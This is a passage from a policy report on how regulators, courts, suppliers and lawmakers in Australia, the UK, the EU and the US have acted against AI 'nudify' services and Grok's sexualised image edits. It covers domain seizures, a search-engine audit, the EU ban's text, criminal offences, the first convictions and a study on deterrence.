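The provider ignored the regulator's polite request but complied with its formal demand within weeks, although both asked for much the same thing. X's replies to India, Brazil and Japan fit the same pattern. One provider's behaviour cannot prove that formal demands work better, but it is rare in this subject for the regulator, the company and the demand all to stay the same.

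eSafety issued another direction in June, and that service promised to comply within three weeks. The regulator then announced that the seven most used nudify services in Australia had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. Three of the seven had returned with age checks, three were closed until they had them, and one had promised to act. All seven could therefore end up open to Australian adults.

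Age checks don't protect a woman whose photo is uploaded by an adult colleague. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, acknowledged that they were no "silver bullet", and her office relied on them because the codes gave it that power. Australia's newer power to block services designed for fake nudes deals with the product itself.

Nobody has yet published evidence that fewer children are being targeted. In September 2025 eSafety said it had received more than twice as many reports from under-18s about digitally altered images in the past 18 months as in the seven years before that. The number of reports would be the obvious measure of success, though publicity can also increase it. eSafety's announcements in May and June 2026 gave figures for visits to the services, but no new figure for reports.

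### Lawsuits and fines elsewhere

San Francisco's lawsuit relies on laws against deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse images, and on California's law against unfair business practices. In May 2025, Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, became the first defendant to settle. It agreed to pay $100,000 and never again run a site that makes non-consensual deepfake pornography. By then, ten of the most visited sites had gone offline or become unreachable from California.

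By February 2026 the total was 11, and a second defendant had settled. Chiu expected the city to win default judgments against three companies that had not defended the case. Such judgments may be hard to enforce against a company with no assets in California. His office was still trying to deliver the papers to another defendant.

The city does not separate the sites that closed everywhere from those that only blocked Californians. The difference is large because a site that only blocks California keeps nearly all of its customers, and a user in Nevada can still use it to make a fake nude image of a woman in San Francisco.

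In the UK, Ofcom (2025) also fined one of the three companies, Itai Tech, £50,000 in November 2025 for running a nudify site without effective age checks, and another £5,000 for failing to answer a demand for information. The investigation had led the site to block UK visitors shortly after it opened, months before the fine, and Ofcom took this into account when it set the amount. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that the company had applied to be struck off the UK company register, which could make the fine hard to collect.

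Italy used privacy law in October 2025, when its data protection authority ordered a company in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing Italian users' data through its nudify service. European privacy law clearly covers the images these services produce, but it has achieved little against such companies. Shultz and colleagues explain that regulators depend largely on victims' complaints, and many victims do not know that the images exist. Authorities can also rarely make companies outside the EU appoint a representative inside it, as they are supposed to.

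### Seizing a website's address

A court can take away a website's address even if the operator never appears. The company that keeps the master list of .com addresses is American, so a US judge can issue a warrant to redirect any .com address, wherever the site's owner and servers are.

US authorities used this power in June 2026 against CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The sites published finished deepfakes, mostly of famous women, including politicians and journalists, and were not nudify services. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey reported hundreds of thousands of images and videos in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. A Council of Europe summary of the case mentions only "thousands".

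A federal judge approved the seizure, the first under the Take It Down Act, after finding probable cause to believe that the sites were violating the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France through an international treaty on cybercrime. French police arrested a suspect in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency.

The arrest may matter more than the domain seizure, because reopening a site is harder from custody and without money. Redirecting an address does not delete any files, so an operator who still has them can reopen under a domain ending that no American company controls. Shultz and colleagues report that New York State prosecutors also seized domains in 2026.

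The law that each authority used determined what the operator had to do to stay in business:

| Action | What the rule required | Would age checks have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety, September 2025 | Deter sexual images of children | Not by themselves |
| Ofcom, November 2025 | Keep children away from pornography | Yes |
| eSafety, May and June 2026 | Keep children from making or seeing sexual images | Yes |
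| San Francisco, from August 2024 | Stop making non-consensual sexual images | No |
| US federal seizure, June 2026 | Stop publishing non-consensual sexual images | No |

Both regulators got a result from a particular company faster than San Francisco did, but they relied mainly on rules about who may use the service, while San Francisco and the federal prosecutors targeted the abuse itself.

### Hosts, registrars and the end of MrDeepFakes

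A supplier brought about the largest closure, that of MrDeepFakes, a website where people shared deepfake pornography, taught one another to make it and paid for custom videos. According to Ding and colleagues, the site opened in 2018, and many members of Reddit's first deepfake forum moved there after Reddit banned the forum that February. By late 2023 it had about 12 million users a month.

On 5 May 2025 the homepage of a major deepfake porn site carried a notice that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently", according to Michigan Public's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). According to the notice, the site had also lost data and could not continue. The site has not reopened.

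The notice did not identify the provider or explain why it had left. Several newsrooms were about to publish an investigation that linked the site to a Canadian pharmacist, and the US Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. Either could have led the provider to leave, as could an ordinary billing dispute. The operator also had reasons to close the site himself and blame somebody else. The date of the closure is known, but nobody can credit it to a particular authority.

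Still, the case shows how much a single supplier can do. MrDeepFakes had stayed online despite years of articles about it, and its only response to a proposed British law had been to block UK visitors in April 2024. If the notice was accurate, one company's decision then closed the site everywhere, without a court judgment or a fine.

Chiu's office also reported that some registrars (the companies that sell domain names) and registries were willing to help take down the sites it was suing. It did not name them or say how many sites closed this way, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

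Companies that host AI models are further back in the chain. eSafety warned Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing them, that Australians were downloading models from it to make sexual images of children. Hugging Face changed its terms in late 2025. People who upload models must now take steps to prevent that misuse, and the company must act when it learns of a breach. eSafety has not published a count of the models that Hugging Face removed, so the change in terms is the only documented effect so far.

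Medeiros and colleagues provide better evidence from a similar site, Civitai, where a ban on models of real people had a measurable effect. They also found that users share such files through file-sharing services and private messaging apps, which are harder to police.

### Payment firms

Cutting off payments to a commercial service should hurt it more than a fine it may never pay. Ding and colleagues note that American state attorneys general have written open letters to payment companies about their role in the trade. No measured change is publicly known to have followed the letters. Ofcom can seek a court order against payment companies, but it is not known to have done so in a nudify case.

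Two features of the trade make it harder to cut off payments. Services sell credits, so a card company may see only an ordinary-looking digital purchase from an unfamiliar company. Operators can also take cryptocurrency, which card companies don't control. French police seized cryptocurrency in the CFAKE case, which suggests that at least some of the money already moves this way.

An authority could buy credits from the most used services each month and record which payment methods still worked. This would cost little, and it would show whether payment companies had acted on a letter and, if services lost payment methods, how quickly they found new ones.

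### App stores and advertising

Investigators have found more than 100 nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores, according to Medeiros and colleagues. Both companies review apps before accepting them, so they have a chance to reject these. However, a nudify app can get past a reviewer by presenting itself as an ordinary photo editor.

In Australia the stores also have legal duties. The app store code requires Apple and Google to be proactive about apps that could expose people to seriously harmful material, such as sexual images of children. After eSafety secured the removal of a video chat service that people had used to groom children, it told both companies it expected them to look for similar apps. In June 2026 it was also examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their duties over nudify services.

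The campaign against Grok also tried to put pressure on the app stores, but neither Apple nor Google is publicly known to have removed the X or Grok app after three US senators wrote to the companies on 9 January.

Removing the Grok app would have had a limited effect. It would have stopped new downloads, but people could still have used the website or copies they already had. The Grok account would also have kept working through X, as it did during the Asian blocks, and Apple and Google could have restricted it only by removing X too. Threatening removal might have worked better than removal itself, because X needs the stores for updates and new users. But neither company is known to have publicly made such a threat in January.

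On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on nudify apps began to apply, the European Commission sent formal questions to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that they must explain how these apps reach people through their services and what they have done about it. They must also explain how they assess the risk of fuelling violence against women and how they stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps, according to Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026).

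These are questions under the Digital Services Act, not accusations, and no answers are public. But asking them gets around a weakness in the law, whose strictest duties apply to the companies that small nudify services use to find customers but not to the services themselves.

Including Meta brings in advertising, which is the least understood of the services that nudify sites rely on. Large platforms in the EU must disclose who is behind an advertisement. But much of the promotion that researchers have found consisted of referral links posted by users and gateway pages that people reach through search engines, rather than conventional paid advertising. Stricter checks on advertisers would miss both, so forum moderators would have to remove the links and search engines would have to stop listing the pages.

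### Search engines and the Agora Digital audit

The best evidence about search engines comes from an audit that Shultz and colleagues published for the German think tank Agora Digital in October 2026. Between 26 and 30 September, they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or candid photos taken without consent. They used ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 of the sites, and collected the results automatically without downloading the images.

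They found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That is about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The headline figure combines several different situations, and one person can appear in more than one row:

| What the search found | Members affected |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images still online | 8 |
| A gateway page linking the person to a nudify tool | 22 |
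| A live page, raw material or a request under the person's name | 11 |
| A search result whose content had gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result for a site that authorities had removed | 26 |

The eight members with images still online were all women, so a stranger could have found sexual deepfakes of about 3% of the women in the Parliament on these sites that week. The one-in-six figure also counts women whose names appear only in leftover search results. Some of the pages behind those results may never have held an image, because site owners sometimes use a politician's name just to attract visitors.

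The audit could also have missed cases. It relied on Google's index to search by name, so it would not find images posted without a name, on sites outside the 200, in private Telegram groups, or on pages Google had not indexed. The true number of women affected could therefore be higher or lower than 46, depending on whether "affected" means that an image exists or that a search connects a woman's name to one.

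The audit has stronger evidence about Google's own behaviour. Nearly four months after CFAKE was seized, Google still returned results from it for the names of ten members. It also returned results for ten members from the domains that New York prosecutors had seized. An earlier audit of national parliaments by the same team found 47 CFAKE records in the index more than a month after the seizure.

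Someone who clicks on such a result will no longer find the pictures. The result does less harm than a live image, but a voter or an employer can still learn from it that the woman's name once appeared on a pornography site. Under privacy law she can ask to have addresses removed one at a time, if she knows they exist.

Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a domain once authorities have seized it. This is a modest demand because a judge has already examined the site, the pages no longer work, and Google could restore the listing if a court reversed the seizure. Google has already been ranking deepfake pornography sites lower since 2024.

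The brief also concludes that current EU rules are failing to stop the harm, but one week of search results can't prove that. Showing whether the rules had any effect would require earlier results from the same sites. The audit is still valuable as a baseline, because the team collected its data two months before the EU's ban took effect. Anyone who repeats the same 7,200 searches in 2027 will be able to compare the number of live images and gateway pages before and after the ban.

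## Banning AI tools that make intimate images of real people

The EU's ban on AI tools that make non-consensual intimate images began to apply on 2 December 2026. Most other responses start after someone has made an image and someone else has found it. The ban lets authorities act against the company that offers a tool without knowing who used it or whom they targeted. According to Euronews (2026), EU law had previously dealt with deepfakes indirectly, as breaches of privacy and transparency rules. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the ban through, said lawmakers saw this as a gap.

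Lawmakers have to decide which tools a ban covers. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes a range from apps advertised for sexualising photos to general face-swapping software. A ban on purpose-built services alone is easy to define, but it leaves out Grok and any app whose maker doesn't mention nudity. A ban on every tool that can make such images would cover most image generators. Another option is to ban general-purpose tools only when they lack adequate safeguards, but then someone has to decide what counts as adequate.

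AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued for this last option while the EU was still negotiating. The group wanted to ban only systems whose providers neither build in adequate safeguards nor act against misuse. It worried that a broader ban would harm open-source AI.

### The text of the EU ban

The EU banned both purpose-built tools and general-purpose tools that lack adequate safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. But it also adds two bans to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. Negotiators agreed on them in May, Parliament approved them in June, and companies had until 2 December to adapt their products.

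The first ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. The second ban applies the same prohibitions to systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It exempts police work and safety testing where national law allows them.

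Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, sets out when each party breaks the rules:

| Who | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a tool intended for such images | Whenever it offers the tool without a reliable way to collect and prove consent |
| Provider of a general-purpose tool | If such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
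| Organisation or professional using a tool | If they use it for the purpose of making such images, but not if it makes one by accident |

The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name, so xAI is the provider of Grok. Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban applies only to the part of a general-purpose tool that generates the forbidden content. xAI could therefore comply by switching off image editing and keeping the chatbot.

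### Consent, and the pictures the ban leaves out

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular image. A woman who posts a holiday photo has not consented to a nude version of it. A company may still offer a nudify service if it can prove that the people pictured agreed. For example, a service that made nude images only of its own customers, after checking each customer's face against the uploaded photo, might be legal. McNamara therefore slightly overstated the measure when calling it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release in June.

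The definition of nudity leaves out much more. The first ban covers realistic depictions of the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, or exposed female breasts or nipples. Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexually explicit activity. The typical picture that caused the outcry in January showed a woman in a bikini or underwear. A tool that made only such pictures would probably not break the first ban, however humiliating they were. It is less clear whether the ban covers pictures of transparent bikinis, like the one in CBS's test of Grok.

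The narrow definition protects apps for trying on clothes and makes the ban easier to justify as a limit on free expression. But a developer could comply with the EU's new rule and still let strangers publicly generate images of a woman stripped to her underwear. Victims would have to rely on other laws, such as the privacy law behind the Amsterdam order.

The ban also covers edits to existing intimate pictures, but only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity. For example, using AI to brighten a stolen nude photo does not violate the ban.

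### Which safeguards are enough

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them that need no significant technical modification. If someone does get round them, the provider has to take reasonable corrective measures.

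A developer could struggle to meet this standard if its rivals do better. Reuters did not ask for nudity when it retested Grok and its rivals, but a regulator could make the same comparison with requests that the ban covers. The word "demonstrably" also matters, because X Corp. did not show Canada's Privacy Commissioner that its fixes worked.

The regulation does not set a maximum failure rate. If a tool refused 99% of a million requests to undress people, it would still make 10,000 pictures. A regulator could call that state of the art or a mass violation. OpenAI and Google have some of the better safeguards, but Koever notes that users can get round them.

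The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the guidelines explain how the bans apply and complement its existing guidelines on the AI Act's other prohibited practices. Companies must therefore comply before the guidance is final. Guidelines like these do not bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow them. Comments could be most useful on failure rates, see-through clothing and proof of consent, where the regulation is most open to interpretation.

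### Who enforces it

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale follow EU rules, are responsible for most systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, built the underlying general-purpose model. It also handles AI built into the largest platforms.

The AI Office is probably responsible for Grok on both grounds, including its separate app and website, which the Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act does not cover. For AI built into a large platform, regulators are supposed to start with the platform's risk assessments under that Act. X's published reports do not mention Grok.

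Most nudify services run on someone else's model, so national authorities are responsible for them, and some are better prepared than others. Germany's Federal Network Agency has had the job since the summer and has more than 40 new posts for its tasks under the AI Act, according to Koever. Ireland's AI Office was five months old when the ban began, and Austria had not yet named an authority, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). In June, one national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the division of work between national authorities and the EU's AI Office was still unclear.

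A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system the Office oversees, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If an authority had sent such a request about Grok on the ban's first day, it might not have had an answer until April 2027. Victims and organisations can also complain directly or rely on the ban in court, so a foundation like Offlimits could use it in a lawsuit without waiting for a regulator.

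The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the AI Act sets the limit at whichever is lower. A nudify operator with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €140,000, if an authority could find it and collect the money. The €35 million figure mainly threatens companies like xAI. A nudify service would probably worry more about being ordered off the market than about the fine.

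### Nine of ten sites on the first day

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December, when the ban took effect. Mantzarlis checked the sites for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, with Benjamin Shultz, who led the Agora Digital audit. The web analytics company Similarweb estimates that the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

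The pair also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who does not exist, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have consent.

The test picture showed nobody real, so the nude results did not themselves break the ban, and they do not show what the sites would have done with a real person's photo. Mantzarlis says only that nobody can verify the safeguards, while the Austrian Greens said none of the tested sites had effective ones. The Greens are probably right, because anyone can tick a box, and recital 12 requires a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. An authority would still need its own evidence, and the operator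 would have a right to reply.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) adds that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the research, and that the one missing site was governed by Estonian law. Operators inside the EU are the most exposed to European fines, so the ban may have led this one to close, but nobody has established the cause.

The result is a baseline for measuring the ban, but it is little evidence of how well authorities will enforce it, because they had no power under the ban until that morning and operators outside Europe had little reason to leave before receiving a letter. In Australia, a UK-based company took nearly three months to withdraw its nudify services after eSafety's formal warning. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has been a target of deepfakes, urged the Commission to take the sites down immediately, but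 in most cases the Commission would have to leave that to national authorities.

A fair test of the ban would repeat the check every month in more than two countries, with a new top ten each time. If researchers tracked only the original ten sites, the ban could look successful even if customers had moved to other sites. Total visits from the EU would be a better measure, though VPN users would appear to come from elsewhere.

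### Bans in the UK, Minnesota and Australia

Other lawmakers set different limits. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws of England and Wales with those of the United States. Two of its four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and another is affiliated with both the institute and MIT.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute tools built to make sexual images of children. It also creates an offence covering tools that generate fake intimate images of adults. Both offences depend on what a tool is for, so they do not normally cover a general-purpose tool like Grok. The planned rules for AI services under Ofcom would have to address that gap. The Next Web reported that the UK planned to have its ban on nudify apps in place by the end of 2026. Mai and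 colleagues knew of no prosecutions under any such law in the UK or the US.

American states define the banned tools differently. Texas prohibits AI systems developed or distributed with the sole intent of making intimate deepfakes, so a service might escape the ban by adding one innocent feature. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make sexual images of children. Minnesota instead regulates what a service does. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not nudify a picture of an identifiable person, let users do so, or advertise nudification. The law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which protects conventional photo-editing software.

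Minnesota's test is simpler for victims than the EU's because they don't have to prove purpose or argue about the state of the art. It is also harsh on a developer whose good filter occasionally fails, which helps explain why xAI is suing to overturn it.

Australia has no general ban on making or selling such tools, only its new power to block services that mainly make fake nudes.

| | What brings a tool under the law | Does it cover Grok? | Status in early December 2026 | First use |
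|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Its purpose, or a lack of adequate safeguards | Yes, for nudity and explicit sexual activity | Applies since 2 December | No case known |
| UK | Its purpose | Not normally | Offences in an act passed in April, with the ban planned by the end of the year | No prosecution known |
| Minnesota | What it lets users do | Probably | Stands while xAI challenges it | xAI's own lawsuit |
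| Australia | What it is mainly designed or used for | Not normally | Power in force | None known |

### Why it is hard to test for the ability

Nudify services use the same editing steps as ordinary photo apps. One is inpainting, in which software replaces a selected part of a picture. It can remove a stranger from a holiday photo or replace a dress with an invented naked body. Developers have tried to remove models' ability to produce nudity, but Mai and colleagues cite research in which inpainting restored it. The ability may also come from combining components that are harmless on their own, so an inspector who checks each one separately could miss it.

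One study that Mai and colleagues cite tested 155 face-swap services directly by asking them to put faces into nude images. About 70% complied, and the rest refused because of some safeguard. The study covered face swaps, which put a real face on another body, so it does not measure how many services would undress a person in a photo. But it suggests that a ban on services that advertise nudity would miss many tools that can produce nude images. The refusals show that at least some of these companies can put safeguards in place.

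Testing whether a tool can make sexual images of children is much harder because a successful test creates illegal material. The UK's new act includes a defence that lets the government authorise organisations to run such tests, but it was not yet operating when Mai and colleagues wrote. The US has no equivalent. The EU regulation allows testing only where national law already gives the tester a defence, so the same test might be legal in one member state but not in another.

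For images of adults, testers can use consenting volunteers, as Reuters and CBS did with Grok. Mantzarlis proposes either a legal safe harbour for tests with real photos that people donate for the purpose, or giving regulators full access to how nudify services process pictures. Donated photos would be cheaper, but the donors' pictures would go to anonymous operators who might keep the nude versions. A regulator would also have to change the photos regularly, or an operator could learn to recognise them and refuse only those.

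Researchers are also developing ways to inspect a model without generating images. One method feeds random noise into a model combined with an add-on file and checks the model's internal activity for signs that the file was trained to make sexual images of children. Hosting sites could use this method to screen uploads. But it does not identify particular victims, and it requires access to the model, which an operator can keep on a private server.

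### Models that people run themselves

Authorities can fine a website or order it blocked, but they have a much harder time acting against someone who has downloaded a free image model and runs it at home. The model's developer cannot see what people do with it, and users can remove any filter the developer installs.

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,661 threads, dated 27 January to 8 March 2026, from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual pictures of people they name or show. Using automated detectors, they identified 15,902 AI-made sexual images. They also counted all 8,203 videos as AI-made sexual content, after finding that more than 98% of a sample of 200 were.

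The detector attributed a little over 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, both open models that people can download. These shares are estimates because the detector infers which model made each file. Users also exchanged thousands of add-on files that adapt a model to a particular person or sexual theme. Removing such a file from one site doesn't stop people who have already saved it from using it.

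About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards ordinary people, driven partly by tools that are easier to use. Some of the difference probably comes from where researchers looked, since MrDeepFakes, a main subject of the earlier work, allowed only celebrities as targets. The classifier used to identify celebrities was also only 88% accurate on a test set of 100 images. Even so, in six weeks one board produced thousands of items showing private individuals.

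The EU ban deals with part of this supply. Koever explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. The original developer does not have to answer for every misuse by strangers, which was AlgorithmWatch's main concern. But the Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which has further parts such as a user interface. Someone who uploads only an add-on file could argue that the ban does not apply because the file is not a system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open models explicitly.

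The argument would be weaker for models that a website runs for its visitors. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics audited "Spaces", the small apps that users publish on Hugging Face, and found that only 3% of those it examined moderated their output. The Next Web concludes that laws against nudify apps leave this gap open. That may be true of laws that depend on a tool's purpose, but the EU ban applies to any AI system, and a Space has an interface and a publisher. It is less clear whether Hugging Face would share responsibility with the publisher.

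The ban probably does not cover people who make the images at home for private reasons. Article 5 forbids the use of a prohibited system, but the AI Act does not impose duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour on his own computer would instead be liable under criminal or privacy law. On the 4chan board, a small group made much of the material for everyone else, and the most prolific member made 780 of the 24,105 items. Identifying a few such members could reduce the board's output more than removing another copy of a model.

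## Punishing users and setting deadlines for removal

The EU ban does not cover someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour on their own computer, and authorities cannot reach many operators of nudify services. Lawmakers have more often targeted the people and companies they can find, by making it a crime to make or share the images and by giving platforms a deadline to remove them. These laws do not require developers to change their products and affect them only indirectly, for example if fear of prosecution drives users away, or if a platform in the same corporate group has to remove images made with the developer's tool.

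### What counts as a crime

Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared the offences in several countries for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, which is preparing its own. The main ones for images of adults are:

| Place | What the offences cover | Is making an image a crime if nobody shares it? | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Making, requesting or sharing | Yes | Only magistrates' courts, which hear less serious cases, can try the offence of making |
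| South Korea | Making, buying, keeping or watching | Yes | 7 years for making, 3 for the rest |
| Canada | Sharing, and some threats to share | No | 10 years |
| Ireland | Sharing or threatening to share, with intent to harm or recklessness | No | 7 years |
| Australia (federal) | Sending | No, but it makes the offence of sending more serious | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the image |
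| United States (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish | No | 2 years |

A man who uses the separate Grok app to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the picture to himself therefore commits none of the Canadian, Irish or US federal offences in the table. If he asks the Grok account on X instead, the picture appears in public, and a court might have to decide whether he or Grok published it. xAI's argument that the user is responsible for the picture would help the prosecutor. Some US states have made creating such images a crime, including Florida, where generating or requesting one can bring five years in prison.

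The British offence, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, came into force only after the Grok scandal. It covers anyone who intentionally creates an intimate image of another person, or asks for one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Because asking is enough, prosecutors do not have to settle whether the user or Grok made the picture. They also do not have to prove a sexual or malicious motive. The offence applies in England and Wales, while Scotland's government has only consulted on a similar one. No national count of convictions under the new offence is publicly known.

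Through Bill C-16, Canada added sexually explicit deepfakes to its existing offence of distributing intimate images. Members of Parliament voted to include "nearly nude" images. Among the requests behind Fontana and colleagues' confirmed cases, 54.1% asked Grok to put someone in a sexualised outfit and 42.2% asked it to remove clothing or increase nudity, with some doing both. A law that covers only nudity could miss many of the images produced by the outfit requests.

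South Korea punishes people who view sexual deepfakes as well as those who make them. Its police were already arresting people over the Telegram chat rooms before parliament passed the tougher law in 2024, so arrest totals alone can't show what effect the heavier penalties had. Irish police had opened 244 investigations by March 2026, but that total is also limited evidence because any of them could end without a charge.

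An EU directive on violence against women requires all member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime by June 2027.

### The first convictions

Court results are much rarer than new laws, and the first sentences varied widely.

William Yeates, a law student in Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under Australia's 2024 law. When he was 18, he turned a teenage girl's graduation photo into pornography, and the images spread through several accounts on X. According to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026), he pleaded guilty to two counts of creating or altering sexual material without consent and two of using a communications service to harass or offend. The victim told the court that the images were fake but "the impact they had is painfully real".

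IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that the judge found Yeates had no malicious motive. He was sentenced to two years and three months, less than a third of the seven-year maximum for someone who both makes and sends such images. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) explains that a release order spared him immediate imprisonment. Leniency towards an 18-year-old who pleads guilty is normal, but the gap shows that a maximum sentence is a poor guide to the likely one.

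The case of Antonio Rotondo shows how long the process can take. He altered photos of women and girls he had found online, including pupils at a Brisbane school and participants in Brisbane Fashion Week, and emailed some of the results to the school. A court ordered him to stop publishing them. He admitted in late 2023 that he had disobeyed, and the court fined him 25,000 Australian dollars for contempt. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay 343,500 dollars in eSafety's civil case against him.

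Police had arrested him in October 2023, but he did not receive his criminal sentence until almost three years later. According to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026), a jury found him guilty of 17 offences, including 11 of stalking. The judge sentenced him to two years, which he had already served while awaiting trial, but he stayed in custody on other charges. He had lived in the Philippines when he made the images, and police could arrest him only after he travelled to Australia.

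The civil case ended sooner than the criminal one and needed no jury. The early court order should have helped victims most, because it required the defendant to stop while the images were still appearing, but he ignored it. A fine for contempt worked no better against someone living abroad.

The first American conviction under the Take It Down Act brought a much longer sentence, though mostly for other crimes, since the Act allows at most two years for an image of an adult. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler of Ohio received 15 years in September 2026. He had harassed several women with threats and with real and AI-made sexual images, and had posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child abuse, and publishing digital forgeries,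 the Act's name for deepfakes.

Strahler also kept harassing women after local police had charged him and a court had released him, until he was imprisoned. The new law still mattered in his case because Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes.

The known arrests of Grok users concern images of children. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make such images, in some cases after X had reported them to the American clearing house for child abuse material. This is the clearest sign so far that Musk's promise of consequences for users had some substance. X can identify its users far more easily than an anonymous nudify service could, and a request to the Grok account is a public, dated record of who asked for what. X is not known to have made similar reports about images of adult women.

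American prosecutors also face a limit that South Korean ones do not. In August 2026, according to Cole, a federal appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech protects a person who keeps AI-made images of child abuse at home, if the images show no real child. The ruling does not protect someone who makes or distributes such images, and it would not protect someone who keeps a fake nude of a real child, such as a neighbour's.

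### Did the American law deter anyone?

If offences deter, there should be fewer images after a law passes. The best attempt to check is by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. The two Princeton researchers followed three forums from November 2024 to September 2025:

- **Website A**, a large forum for sexual material with a section for fakes, AI images and deepfakes. They do not name it, to avoid advertising it.
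- **Website B**, an unnamed image board whose users label their own posts, with labels such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
- **4chan's "Adult Requests" board**, where people ask strangers to find or make sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for a fake sexual image of somebody, often described as a girlfriend, classmate or colleague.

They tested two events together because only a week separated them. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, which made it almost certain to become law, and MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May.

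The researchers used a method called synthetic control, because a forum may be growing anyway and simply comparing posts before and after those dates could mistake that growth for an effect. For each deepfake section, they mixed ordinary pornography sections of the same site in the proportions that best matched the deepfake section's activity before the events. The mix's activity afterwards served as an estimate of what would have happened in the deepfake section without the events. For example, if the mix predicts 1,000 posts for a week in June and the deepfake section has 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts.

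To see whether a gap like that could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for every ordinary section as if the law had targeted it. If the law had a real effect, the deepfake section should stand out from the others.

| Section | Average gap in posts a week, compared with the estimate | How strongly the section stood out |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |
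| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |

The first three results point to more activity, and the last two are not unusual enough to be evidence of a change. The number of newly active contributors also rose, by about 111 a week in Website A's deepfake section and 11 a week in Website B's "AI-generated" section. The 4chan gap is the largest but statistically the weakest, because with only nine other sections for comparison, it would rank first by chance one time in ten.

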